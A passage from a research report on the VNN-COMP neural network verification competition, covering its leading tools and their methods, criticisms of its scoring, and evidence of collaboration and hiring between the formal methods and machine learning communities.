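| n2v | Vanderbilt | – | 41.0% |
| SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen | – | 27.7% |
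| ACT | New South Wales | – | 27.1% |
| nnenum | Stony Brook | 46.3% | 20.4% |
| SobolBox | IIT Gandhinagar | 37.1% | 18.8% |
| Agate | independent | – | 0% |

Scores are relative to the best tool and the benchmarks change, so a tool's share can fall without the tool getting worse. NeuralSAT fell to fourth place at least partly because its wrong answers rose from 5 to 94. Agate scored zero largely because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples.

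Vibecheck was the surprise of the 2026 competition. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combining published methods from both communities. It finished within three percentage points of the winner and gave no wrong answers in the regular track. Bak's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh. A public set of problems with automatic scoring probably made the work much easier, because a coding agent could test each change immediately.

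The problems from the original Reluplex paper also give a rough measure of progress. In 2017, some took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in that benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

### Where the leading tools came from

α,β-CROWN came from machine learning. Its basic method, CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2018, bounds each ReLU by straight lines, as in the background section. The upper line is fixed, but there is a choice of lower line, because ReLU(z) is at least αz for any α between 0 and 1. The "α" part of the tool adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step improvement that people use to train networks, until the bound is as tight as it can make it.

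The "β" part handles case splits. Suppose a verifier is computing a lower bound on z, which lies between −2 and 2, when the ReLU is on, so z ≥ 0. The whole range gives a bound of −2. But for any β ≥ 0, z − βz is no larger than z when z ≥ 0, so a lower bound on z − βz is also a lower bound on z. With β = 1, the expression is 0 everywhere, and the bound improves from −2 to 0, the true minimum. The program finds good values of β by the same gradient method and can work on many cases at once on a GPU.

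Reluplex also reached complete answers by splitting ReLUs into cases. α,β-CROWN's developers credit their branch and bound to a 2018 NeurIPS paper by Rudy Bunel and colleagues, which treated several earlier methods, including Reluplex, as forms of branch and bound. So the idea reached them through a machine learning paper published before VNN19. They took mixed integer programming and cutting planes (extra constraints that tighten a bound) from optimisation, a field separate from both communities.

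NeuralSAT came from formal methods. ThanhVu Nguyen's group at George Mason University based it on the design of SMT solvers. It treats "this ReLU is on" as a true-or-false variable, tries assignments, and calculates bounds to check whether any input is consistent with them. If no input is, it records the reason and never tries that combination again. In the toy network, where the two ReLUs are never positive together, NeuralSAT would record the rule "not both on". In a large network, one such rule can eliminate many branches.

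NeuralSAT borrowed GPU computing and quick-to-calculate bounds from machine learning. The group has also taken formal methods ideas to machine learning conferences. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al., NeurIPS) applies an old method for verifying software and hardware. It splits a network into parts, proves that the values passing between two parts stay within some set, and assumes this in the next proof. On 7 networks and 140 properties, the method verified nearly seven times as many problems as the leading verifiers.

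PyRAT's developers at CEA List started from abstract interpretation, a formal methods technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. They use sets called *zonotopes*, which record how quantities depend on one another. In the toy network, interval arithmetic treats x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2 as independent and puts their sum between −4 and 4. A zonotope stores both in terms of x1 and x2, so the terms cancel and the sum is exactly 0.

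PyRAT now also uses ReLU splitting with GPU calculation. Its team ran it on the machine without a GPU in 2025 and on one with a GPU in 2026. Four of seven tools used a GPU in 2025, and ten of thirteen did in 2026. Formal methods groups have taken up the hardware and batch calculation that machine learning researchers brought to the problem.

Some ideas in the competition came through the workshops. These contributions are small, but each led to something that other groups used. PyRAT's rule for choosing which input range to split appeared as a poster at WFVML in 2022. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues presented work on camera movement at WFVML in 2023, and a simplified version is now a benchmark. Another benchmark, on sentence classifiers, builds on a 2023 FoMLAS paper.

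### How far the standard has spread

Participation has both fallen and risen. Demarchi and colleagues counted 11 participants and 12 benchmarks in 2022. The 2025 competition ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks, and the 2026 competition ranked 13 on 30. The 13 included all seven from 2025 and six new ones. Three of the new tools came from people who were already organising the competition or entering tools. David Shriver, who had already written a VNN-LIB parser, developed a fourth, Agate. Only ACT and Bright came from universities new to the competition.

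Few of the entries came from machine learning groups. In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only one whose team had its home in that community. SuperSimple could count as a second in 2026, since its author, Konstantin Kaulen, also works on certified training. The rest came from formal methods, software engineering and control, apart from a few individuals who are hard to place. The competition does rank tools from both communities together, but machine learning's part in it comes more from one strong team than from broad participation.

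The formats are also used outside the competition. CAISAR, a platform that sends a problem to several verifiers, has written VNN-LIB files since June 2023, according to OCaml's *package caisar*. NNV's 2023 version added direct support for ONNX and VNN-LIB. Python users can install *vnnlib*, Shriver's parser, which extends an example that Bak wrote for the competition. Daggitt's team released parsers for C++, Python, Julia and Agda with VNN-LIB 2.0, and found them between 2 and 1,000 times as fast as the parsers in some existing verifiers.

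The competition adopted version 2.0 quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every regular benchmark in 2026 came in both versions and that four of the six extended ones came only in 2.0. Tools handled most of the version 2.0 files and fell back to version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 next year.

Use in machine learning papers is harder to judge. One of the benchmarks, on networks that help to run databases and video streaming, became a NeurIPS paper in 2024, and its authors included Zhang and Gagandeep Singh. α,β-CROWN's developers have tested newer methods on it, including Clip-and-Verify, from December 2025. According to Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*, an online table of published results, Clip-and-Verify verified the same 194 properties as α,β-CROWN in 1,166 seconds, compared with α,β-CROWN's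 1,581. These examples come from people who enter the competition, so they are weak evidence about other researchers.

Certified training papers have good reason not to use the competition's benchmarks, which consist of existing networks, because certified training produces new ones. They usually report results on standard image sets instead, as De Palma did.

In 2026 Kaulen proposed a competition benchmark of six networks made by certified training. Kaulen had first run α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems from these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them (5%), and on 14% of the problems from one network. Timeouts are a problem for certified training as well, because a network's extra robustness isn't counted if nobody can finish the proof. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the 60 instances Kaulen chose, NeuralSAT 33% and PyRAT 27%.

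### Criticisms and the organisers' replies

Most verifiers assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing techniques therefore cannot certify that the software is free of faults. It presents 912 verification problems written as C programs, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, in the format of SV-COMP, the competition for software verifiers.

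The organisers themselves ran into rounding problems in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, the top three tools kept their places, but the number of wrong answers charged to SobolBox rose from 55 to 437, and NNV and nnenum swapped places.

A tolerance can force the organisers to accept two contradictory answers. Suppose the property is that the toy network's output never reaches 2.00005. This is true, since the maximum is 2, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 the inputs (1, 1) would pass as a counterexample. In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on inputs. A counterexample whose output fell short of violating the property by less than 0.0001 still earned its points, but no longer counted as proof that other tools were wrong. Ladner and colleagues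 call this a compromise. It makes the scoring consistent, but a proof about real numbers is still not a proof about the running program. PyRAT's team, for example, claims floating-point soundness only for calculations on ordinary processors, and it now competes on a machine with a GPU.

A more basic weakness is that the organisers can only catch a false proof if another tool finds a counterexample. If a tool guesses "holds" whenever it is stuck, and the organisers catch a share p of the guesses, each guess earns 10(1 − p) − 150p points on average, which is positive when p is below 1/16, or about 6%. On hard instances, where nobody can find counterexamples, guessing could raise a tool's score. SobolBox comes close to doing this openly. It searches for violations by sampling and optimisation and reports unsat if its estimated output range contains none, and its author describes these results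 as unsound.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou et al., 2025) tests verifiers for false proofs using networks trained to contain hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof on those instances must be false. It revealed bugs in leading verifiers. Machine learning researchers, including Zhang, did this work, although soundness is usually the formal methods community's concern. α,β-CROWN's team entered a version as a benchmark, and Edoardo Manino, one of the organisers, proposed another set of problems with known answers. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a checkable proof for every unsat answer, which would remove the need to catch false ones.

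Participants also have a lot of influence over the benchmarks. Teams with a tool in the competition proposed at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, including seven from α,β-CROWN's team. The same teams vote on which benchmarks enter the regular track. Bak, Johnson, Kaulen, Ladner and Nguyen helped run the competition and had tools in it.

The extended track partly addresses this, because a majority can move a benchmark there but can't stop the organisers from scoring it. In both 2025 and 2026, every benchmark received at least one vote. Proposing a benchmark also doesn't seem to guarantee a good result on it. CORA's team came eighth on the benchmark it proposed, and α,β-CROWN came first or tied for first on all six extended benchmarks. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the score calculations.

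Tuning is harder to defend, because an ordinary user with a new network has no benchmark-specific settings. Teams may set up their tools differently for each benchmark, and NNV's developers say they do. The organisers have listed less tuning among their ideas for the future. Kaulen entered SuperSimple partly to show what a simple tool achieves. It runs a standard attack, then tries bounds without splitting, and it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances (46%). Some benchmarks are so easy that they don't distinguish good verifiers from basic ones.

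The networks are mostly small by the standards of machine learning. The two vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and they classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. In the sentence benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units takes the list as input. The verifier examines only the classifier, not the language model.

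Kaulen and colleagues replied to this kind of concern by pointing to a significant increase in the diversity, complexity and scale of the benchmarks. Two of the 2026 benchmarks include networks with more than 60 million parameters, but the networks in one take only two numbers as input and those in the other only five. The benchmarks have grown, but one can learn little from them about the models most machine learning researchers now work on.

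### Competition papers and the AAAI lab

Entering a tool in the competition takes months of engineering but does not itself produce a publication. Since 2025, teams and benchmark proposers have been able to write a four- to six-page paper for SAIV's proceedings. The organisers took the idea from SV-COMP, whose entrants publish similar papers at TACAS to explain a tool and its strategy.

Submissions receive only a light review. In 2025 they were due by 15 May, with decisions due ten days later, and members of the participating teams served as reviewers. Authors also had to write before the results existed, because teams submitted their tools in July. In 2026 the organisers again planned ten days for review (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

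The four papers in the 2025 volume describe NeuralSAT, NNV, PyRAT and SobolBox. α,β-CROWN's team did not write one. Its members already had NeurIPS and ICLR papers on their methods, which probably made a short paper in a formal methods series less attractive to them. The formal methods teams seem to benefit more from the new papers.

The organisers also tried to reach people outside the existing group with a half-day lab at the AAAI conference in Singapore on 21 January 2026, for benchmark proposers, tool developers and "the Broader AI Community". According to the programme on the VNN-COMP website, Kaulen, Daggitt, Manino and others gave talks in the first half on verification, the competition's history and the file formats. In the second half, participants could run verifiers in online notebooks and learn how to write an ONNX file and a VNN-LIB property, package a benchmark and submit a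 tool.

Inviting benchmark proposals was a sensible way to recruit machine learning researchers, because proposing a benchmark takes far less work than building a verifier. It is unclear whether this worked. Six months later, the competition had nearly twice as many tools, but most of the new entries came from people who already knew it.

### What needed the workshops

ONNX would exist without any of these meetings, since the machine learning industry needed it anyway. The main verification methods would exist too, since CROWN, Reluplex and branch and bound for networks all appeared before VNN19.

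Some competition would probably have appeared too. Formal methods researchers have run competitions for decades. On the 2025 VNN-COMP website, the organisers named SV-COMP and ARCH-COMP, a competition for hybrid systems, as models. ARCH-COMP already had a category for neural network controllers in 2019. A property format based on SMT-LIB was also an obvious idea.

The workshops probably gave researchers one format and one set of problems instead of several. A competition started at VNN20, after the benchmark effort at VNN19, and from 2021 it required entrants to support the VNN-LIB format. Developers therefore supported VNN-LIB even though it had no formal grammar until December 2025.

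The meetings matter less to the competition now. Teams take part remotely and don't have to attend SAIV. The symposium provides a yearly deadline, an audience for the results and a place to publish, but another conference could provide these too.

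## Joint papers across the two communities

Teams from formal methods and machine learning can enter the same competition for years without working together, but a joint paper takes months of shared work. Its date also lets readers check whether the collaboration began before or after a workshop.

No published study seems to have counted joint papers on neural network verification across the two communities, or citations between conferences such as CAV and NeurIPS, though a few have looked at related questions.

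### The nearest bibliometric studies

In *Deep Learning Formal Models*, Boukhari, Choutri and colleagues drew an author network from 16,205 papers from 2017 to 2024 in the academic database Scopus. Their search was far too broad, because a paper on deep neural networks qualified if it mentioned formal verification or just "performance", which nearly all such papers mention. The ten most cited papers include one on image segmentation and one on removing noise from pictures. The network also identifies authors by surname and initial, so the more than 300 papers under "Zhang Y" are surely by many people.

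*Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, February 2026) is a much narrower review. Newcomb and Ochoa searched four digital libraries, found 916 papers and kept 46, of which 22 came from Springer, the publisher of the CAV and SAIV proceedings. The search missed most of the machine learning side because NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR publish their papers elsewhere. They counted papers by country, year and citations, but not who wrote with whom. *A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder, 2025) deliberately covers only the formal methods community.

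Visualisation researchers have come closer to the missing study in their own field. They design charts and tools that help people judge whether to trust a machine learning model, and they too wanted closer ties with machine learning researchers. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2022) maps a network of everyone who had written papers on the subject, partly to find missing links between the communities. Machine learning conferences already hosted many workshops on the topic, but collaboration was still difficult. In the follow-up, *Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (2024), the largest cluster held about 70% of all connections, up from about 41% in 2020. That growth could have come entirely from visualisation groups working with one another, so a study of neural network verification would have to label each author's home community before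 counting links.

### Twelve papers behind the tools and the competition

A small initial count covers five papers behind the verifier α,β-CROWN (from CROWN in 2018 to a 2025 paper on cutting planes), three papers behind Marabou (2019 to 2022), and the competition's reports for 2023 to 2026. Each person counts once per row, and the rules for assigning home communities are the same as for speakers.

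| Papers | Authors | Formal methods | Machine learning | Control, robotics, security | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (5) | 18 | 0 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Marabou (3) | 16 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Competition reports (4) | 14 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The α,β-CROWN and Marabou papers have no author in common. Only two of the twelve papers, the 2025 and 2026 competition reports, have authors from both communities. Both depend on Konstantin Kaulen, who could also count under other AI. If Christopher Brix counted as a formal methods researcher because of his group in Aachen, the cutting-plane paper would be the third. The total is therefore between none and three. The sample probably understates joint work, since it follows two tools that started in different communities.

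Researchers in the two communities cite each other's work more readily than they write papers together. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori et al., 2022), whose team included Clark Barrett and Corina Păsăreanu, cites 39 earlier papers on verifying neural networks. Of these, 18 eventually appeared at machine learning venues, 14 at formal methods or programming languages venues, and seven at AAAI, security conferences and elsewhere. This is one bibliography from a mixed team, but the team's formal methods researchers clearly knew the machine learning literature.

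They also used a bound they call "DeepPoly/CROWN", which has two names because two groups published nearly the same method within weeks of each other. CROWN appeared at NeurIPS in December 2018, and DeepPoly, by Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, appeared at the programming languages conference POPL in January 2019.

### An attack and a verifier in 2017

Some researchers from the two communities were writing papers together before the first workshop. In September 2017, seven months before FoMLAS first met, Nicholas Carlini of Berkeley posted *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* with Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill of Stanford. Carlini had co-developed a leading attack on neural networks, and the Stanford researchers had built Reluplex.

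An attack finds an altered picture that fools a network, but it cannot show that no smaller change would do the same, so the team used Reluplex, which can. They started with the size of change that Carlini's attack needed, checked whether any change up to half that size would fool the network, and kept halving the remaining range until it was narrower than 0.001. If the attack needed a change of 0.042 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, this took six Reluplex queries.

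They also wanted to measure the total change over all pixels, which Reluplex did not support. They wrote the absolute value |x| as ReLU(2x) − x, which avoided changing the program but added a ReLU for each of the picture's 784 pixels and slowed the search.

The test network had fewer than 100 hidden units, yet Reluplex finished only 38 of 90 problems on it. On those, the attack came within about 12% of the smallest change that could fool the network. The team then examined adversarial training, a defence previously supported only by experiments. On the 35 problems that Reluplex finished both with and without the defence, the average smallest change rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of about 4.2. In seven of the 35, the defence made the network easier to fool. No attack could have provided these results, but they cover only a tiny network and the problems that the verifier could finish.

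This famous collaboration does not count as joining formal methods and machine learning under the home community rule. Carlini belongs to the third group because he had published his attack at a security conference, although the defence he was testing came from machine learning. The paper has no acknowledgements, so it is unclear how the authors met. They could have met without a workshop, since Stanford and Berkeley are close to each other.

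### A poster at WFVML in 2022

Of the 23 papers on ICML's programme for WFVML in 2022, only the one by Wu and colleagues clearly has authors from both communities. Haoze Wu, Barrett and Păsăreanu came from formal methods, and Alexander Robey and Hamed Hassani of the University of Pennsylvania came from machine learning. Three of Robey and Hassani's colleagues at Pennsylvania, including George Pappas, came from control. The ninth author, Teruhiro Tagomori, was at Stanford and the Japanese security company NRI Secure.

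They wanted to prove robustness to changes such as snow on a street sign, which can't be described as "each pixel changes by at most 0.1". They trained a second network, a generative model, that takes a picture and a short list of numbers z and returns the picture with more or less snow, fog or blur. They then joined it to the classifier to make a single network with z as its input. The property to verify is that the classifier gives the same answer for every z up to some size δ, which a verifier can handle as an ordinary query.

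The difficulty was in the generative model's last layer, which usually consists of sigmoid units. A sigmoid is a smooth S-shaped curve, so it can't be split into two straight pieces like a ReLU. Wu and colleagues adapted an established formal methods technique called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Replace each curve with the region between two straight lines and run the verifier.
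2. If the verifier finds no counterexample, the property holds, because the region contains the curve.
3. If it finds one, run that input through the real network. If the real network fails too, the property is false.
4. Otherwise, add a bent line that passes through the curve at that point and rules out the false counterexample, then run the verifier again.

In one test on handwritten digits, refinement raised the average δ that the team could prove from 0.139 to 0.157. The average time rose from about 8 seconds to 84.

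The paper doesn't say who did what, but the authors' earlier work suggests a division of labour. Marabou, which ran the queries, came from Barrett and Wu's side. The Pennsylvania group had been training classifiers on generated changes of weather and lighting since 2020, and its method was one of four that the team compared. The team could prove robustness to slanting at δ = 0.1 for 86.6% of correctly classified digits with the Pennsylvania method and 62.4% with ordinary training. All of these proofs cover only the changes that the generative model produces, so if it draws snow badly, they don't establish robustness to real snow.

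WFVML cannot have caused this collaboration, because the team posted the paper in June 2022 and the workshop met on 22 July. Barrett was one of the workshop's organisers, which probably explains how the paper got there.

### Two papers from 2025 and 2026

Christopher Brix has worked with both the organizers of VNN-COMP and the team that keeps winning it. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) includes a note in which the α,β-CROWN team credits him with helping to develop its verifier, but not with working on the competition's benchmarks. He also wrote *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) with Duo Zhou, Grani Hanasusanto and Huan Zhang, who leads the α,β-CROWN group.

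Their method uses cases that the verifier has already settled to tighten the bound on the rest. Take the toy network from the background section, and let z₁ and z₂ be 1 when the first or second ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. Each ReLU outputs at most 2, and only when it is on, so the network's output is at most 2z₁ + 2z₂, which gives a loose bound of 4. Once the verifier has proved that the output never exceeds 3 when both ReLUs are on, it can exclude that case by adding the constraint z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1. The bound for all remaining cases drops to 2, so the output never exceeds 3 in any case.

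This inequality expresses the same fact as NeuralSAT's rule "not both on" and tightens bounds elsewhere in the search. Hanasusanto works in optimisation, the field cutting planes come from. The acknowledgements list Schmidt Sciences and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) as funders. Brix and Zhang probably met through the competition, so the paper has a plausible link to the workshops. Brix's home community is unclear, which weakens the case for counting this as a joint paper across the two communities.

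*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) is more clearly a joint paper than the previous example, but its link to the workshops is weaker. Its co-authors include Katz and Jan Křetínský, the organiser of LiVe in 2018, from formal methods, and Zhouxing Shi, a co-leader of the α,β-CROWN team in 2024, from machine learning.

In one joint paper, researchers wanted people to be able to write a property in plain language, such as "the bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded". A language model picks out the object and the change, here "beak" and "occlude". An image model finds the beak in the picture, and a program writes the query for an existing verifier. In tests with bird photographs, the language models identified the object correctly 85% to 98% of the time. Finding it in the picture was much harder, with the best single setting succeeding 55% of the time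 and at least one setting right in 83% of cases. A proof about the wrong patch is useless, so the user has to approve the location before the verifier runs.

Most of the machine learning in this system is off the shelf, so there is little in the paper to show what Shi contributed separately. The two sides had been in contact earlier, however. After the 2024 competition, held at SAIV, the Marabou team thanked the α,β-CROWN team for finding that Marabou had given unsound results on a vision transformer benchmark, apparently because an external optimiser reported no solution where counterexamples should have existed. The joint paper followed about a year and a half later. This is the clearest evidence linking one of these events to a cross-community paper, but it is circumstantial, since the thanks went to the team and not to Shi personally.

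FMCAD accepted the paper for its 2026 conference. Judging by their titles, three other accepted papers are about verifying or approximating neural networks. Katz and Wu co-wrote two of them, with no one from the α,β-CROWN team.

Collaboration within formal methods seems easier than collaboration across the two communities. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, by Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, has eleven authors, including developers of Marabou, NNV and PyRAT. At least seven of them had organised, spoken at or published at FoMLAS or SAIV. If the workshops at CAV did lead to joint papers, many of those papers may have been between formal methods groups.

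### Why a joint paper after a workshop proves little

When two people attend the same workshop and later publish together, the workshop may have introduced them, but so may a shared employer. At WFVML 2022 in Baltimore, where Singh gave an invited talk, Zhang and four others presented an early version of a benchmark of networks that help to run databases and video streaming. Singh had become a co-author by the time of the 2024 NeurIPS paper, but he and Zhang then both worked at the University of Illinois, where they could meet more easily than at a workshop. Păsăreanu's paper with Klas Leino at FoMLAS in 2022 has a similar explanation, because both were at Carnegie Mellon.

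Funders can have the same effect, since a grant that requires one investigator from each field will produce joint papers with or without a workshop. The NSF's record for the final version of *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists three NSF awards. Because the NSF funds a large share of American computer science, this is weak evidence that the funding brought the authors together, but the evidence for most workshops is no stronger.

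Joint papers also become more common as a field grows. With 50 researchers in each community, there are 2,500 possible cross-community pairs, and if one pair in 500 writes a paper, there are five papers. With 100 in each, the same rate gives 20 papers from 10,000 pairs, although nobody is more willing to collaborate. Real growth would probably be slower, because people don't take on twice as many co-authors when their field doubles in size. Even so, a rising count by itself would not show that the workshops worked.

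A machine learning researcher who attends a formal verification workshop is already interested in the subject and might have found a collaborator without attending.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

A better test would start with pairs of researchers, one from each community, who had never written together before a given workshop. It would match each pair who both attended with a similar pair in which at least one person did not. The matching would consider whether the two people shared an employer, a funder or a co-author, and how much each had already published on verification. If the attending pairs wrote more joint papers over the next three years, employers, funders and the growth of the field would be unlikely explanations. Enthusiasm could still explain the difference, since it is hard to match on.

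One workshop would be too small to show whether attending leads to joint papers. Suppose 30 people from each community attended, making 900 pairs, and one pair in 500 would have written a paper within three years anyway. The expected number of papers would be 1.8 if the workshop had no effect and 3.6 if it doubled the rate. Even with no effect, four or more papers would appear about 11% of the time. Over ten such workshops, the expected numbers would be 18 and 36, a difference that chance is unlikely to produce. The test would also need lists of attendees' names, and the organisers have published only programmes.

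SAIV's organisers could run a cleaner experiment by assigning seats at their round tables at random. People who shared a table would then differ from people who didn't only by chance, including in how enthusiastic they were. The experiment would measure the effect of sharing a table, not of attending, but the organisers would only have to keep the seating plan and look for joint papers three years later.

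## Hiring and careers across the two communities

Job moves between the two communities are stronger evidence than joint papers that the communities have come together. Co-authors can stay in their own groups, but someone who takes a job in the other community works every day with people who publish at different conferences. Most of the evidence for these moves comes from personal and university pages, which people write to present themselves well and often leave undated.

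A move counts as a crossing here if a researcher from the formal methods community joined a machine learning group, or the reverse. Four well-known verification researchers have changed employers in ways that look like crossings, but only Alessandro De Palma clearly made one. The table also includes a student who moved more recently.

| Person | Trained in | Post | On a workshop programme before the post? | Supervisor or colleague who could explain it |
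|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alessandro De Palma | machine learning | Imperial College London, then Inria by 2024 | unclear; probably WFVML 2022 | M. Pawan Kumar |
| Huan Zhang | machine learning | Illinois, 2023 | yes, VNN19 and WFVML 2022 | Zico Kolter |
| Gagandeep Singh | formal methods | Illinois, 2021 | none known | Martin Vechev |
| Haoze Wu | formal methods | VMware Research internship, 2021 | yes, VNN19 | Clark Barrett |
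| Haoze Wu | formal methods | Amherst College, 2024 | yes, several | Clark Barrett |
| Lei Huang | formal methods, as an undergraduate | master's degree at Illinois, by 2026 | none known | Yedi Zhang and Fu Song |

### Four well-known researchers

De Palma took his doctorate at Oxford, then held postdoctoral posts at Imperial and at Inria, the French national computing institute, according to LSE's page *Dr Alessandro De Palma*. His first verification papers in the ML Anthology, a database of machine learning publications, appeared at UAI in 2020 and ICLR in 2021, so his home community is machine learning. His co-authors from those posts include Alessio Lomuscio at Imperial and Caterina Urban at Inria, who works on abstract interpretation, the technique PyRAT's developers started from.

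At Inria, De Palma worked with formal methods researchers on a machine learning problem. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), De Palma, Durand and colleagues studied "catastrophic overfitting", in which a network trained against a quick one-step attack still resists that attack, but its resistance to stronger ones falls to about zero. They found that certified training, tuned for the purpose, can prevent this. Serge Durand, a joint first author, belonged to both Urban's institution and CEA List. He had a poster at WFVML in 2022, and De Palma seems to have co-written a paper there too, but working at the same institute is enough to explain the collaboration.

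Zhang has moved only partly from machine learning into formal methods. His doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and his postdoctoral years at Carnegie Mellon were both in machine learning groups. In August 2023 he joined the electrical and computer engineering department at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. According to the university's *Huan Zhang*, he now teaches courses on machine learning and on verifying embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as cars. The verification course covers a formal methods subject.

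Zhang had been on workshop programmes since 2019, but he had other advantages when he applied. His team had won VNN-COMP in 2021 and 2022, and he held a 2022 fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, a private funder. The workshops may still have helped him indirectly, since the competition grew out of them.

Singh was hired within his own field. He studied at ETH Zurich under Martin Vechev and Markus Püschel and won a dissertation award in programming languages. In October 2021, Seidlitz described him as being in his first year on the Illinois faculty (*Breakthroughs in Automated Formal Reasoning Lead to Gagandeep Singh's Prestigious Dissertation Award*). He has regularly taught a course there on formal methods for software. VMware Research also listed him as an affiliated researcher while he was at Illinois.

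Singh's publications changed much more than his job did. The news list on his page, *Gagandeep Singh*, includes one paper at the three main machine learning conferences in 2022 and six at formal methods and programming languages conferences that year. For 2024, it includes eight at the machine learning conferences and one at the others. The list may be incomplete, and much of the growth in machine learning papers came from work on language models, which drew in researchers from many fields.

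Wu finished his doctorate under Barrett at Stanford in 2024 with the thesis *Bridging the Gap Between Automated Logical Reasoning and Machine Learning*. Amherst, a small liberal arts college, hired him the same year, and in his first term he taught artificial intelligence and introductory computer science, according to his CV. His research combines the two fields, but he works in a small general department, so his hiring does not count as a move into a machine learning group.

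### Moves in 2025 and 2026

De Palma, the clearest case of a researcher crossing between the two communities, has since left formal methods for the London School of Economics (LSE), where he is an assistant professor in data science. His 2024 paper lists Inria as his employer, and a profile he registered with the Scala Workshop in April 2026 lists LSE, so he probably moved in 2025. LSE's *Assistant Professor in Data Science* (2024) advertised a permanent post in the statistics department, possibly the one he took.

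Huang moved in the other direction. As an undergraduate at ShanghaiTech University, Huang worked with the formal methods researchers Yedi Zhang and Fu Song, and later began a master's degree at Illinois under Huan Zhang. Huang's page, *Lei Huang*, still lists formal methods first among several interests. Kaulen and colleagues do not list Huang on the α,β-CROWN team for 2025, but Ladner and colleagues do for 2026, so Huang probably joined between the two competitions. This is a small example because Huang had no established home community to leave.

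Luca Marzari, who finished a doctorate in Verona in early 2026, is harder to place in either community. He wrote his thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, under Alessandro Farinelli, who works on AI and robotics, and Ferdinando Cicalese, who works on algorithms. In April he started a postdoc at TU Wien in Vienna. He trained in neither community, so his move does not count as a crossing from one to the other.

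### The supervisors already knew one another

Several of these researchers' supervisors and hosts served together on the committee of the *2nd Workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Katz, 2019). Its twelve members included Barrett, Wu's supervisor; Vechev, Singh's supervisor; and Lomuscio, later De Palma's co-author at Imperial. Nina Narodytska of VMware Research, who later became Wu's mentor there, was co-chair.

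Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford was also on the committee. She supervised the doctorate of Min Wu, who then joined Barrett's group at Stanford, according to *Min Wu PhD*. Wu's move was within formal methods, and a supervisor's recommendation would be an ordinary way to make it.

Working on the committee may have brought these senior researchers closer, in which case FoMLAS helped their students, even those who did not attend. But the chairs more likely recruited people they already knew. Barrett and Katz had written Reluplex together, and Barrett and Lomuscio had run VNN19 that spring.

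### VMware Research, DeepMind and the start-ups

VMware Research, a software company's laboratory, has the best-documented links with the workshops. In September 2020 Wu gave a talk there on verifying the fairness of Decima, a neural network that schedules jobs on computer clusters. He returned as an intern in 2021, with Narodytska, Singh and the security researcher Mahmood Sharif as mentors. The internship led to a paper on verifying such schedulers, written with his mentors and Barrett, which Wu presented at FoMLAS in July 2022. Barrett and Narodytska's work on the 2019 workshop may have led to the internship.

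Wu was an intern again in 2023, this time with Narodytska alone. The two of them and Barrett wrote a paper on using language models to help verify programs, which appeared at ICLR in 2024. The laboratory gave formal methods researchers a way into machine learning research. Narodytska, Singh and Wu all came from formal methods, so there is no sign in these records that it also hired from the machine learning community.

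DeepMind researchers helped establish interval bounds as a training method in 2018, and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham represented the company's verification work at VNN19. Rudy Bunel, who had worked on branch and bound at Oxford, also joined DeepMind and continued to publish with De Palma. The group's background was mainly in machine learning, optimisation and control, so its verification work is not evidence that DeepMind recruited from the formal methods community.

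Companies have also grown out of verification research. In his 2024 slides, Johnson listed Safe Intelligence and LatticeFlow as examples of technology transfer, along with a verification library for MATLAB, MathWorks' engineering software. Safe Intelligence grew out of Lomuscio's work at Imperial, and LatticeFlow out of Vechev's group at ETH Zurich. Both professors had roles in the workshops, but they also had their own students to recruit and universities that help set up companies. Any firm that checks customers' AI systems needs machine learning engineers, so hiring them would not show that a workshop had brought the communities together.

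### Jobs advertised on the workshops' mailing list

Only three of the 27 threads on the vnn-list mailing list up to February 2026 advertised jobs, all in 2019. A fourth advert followed in April 2026.

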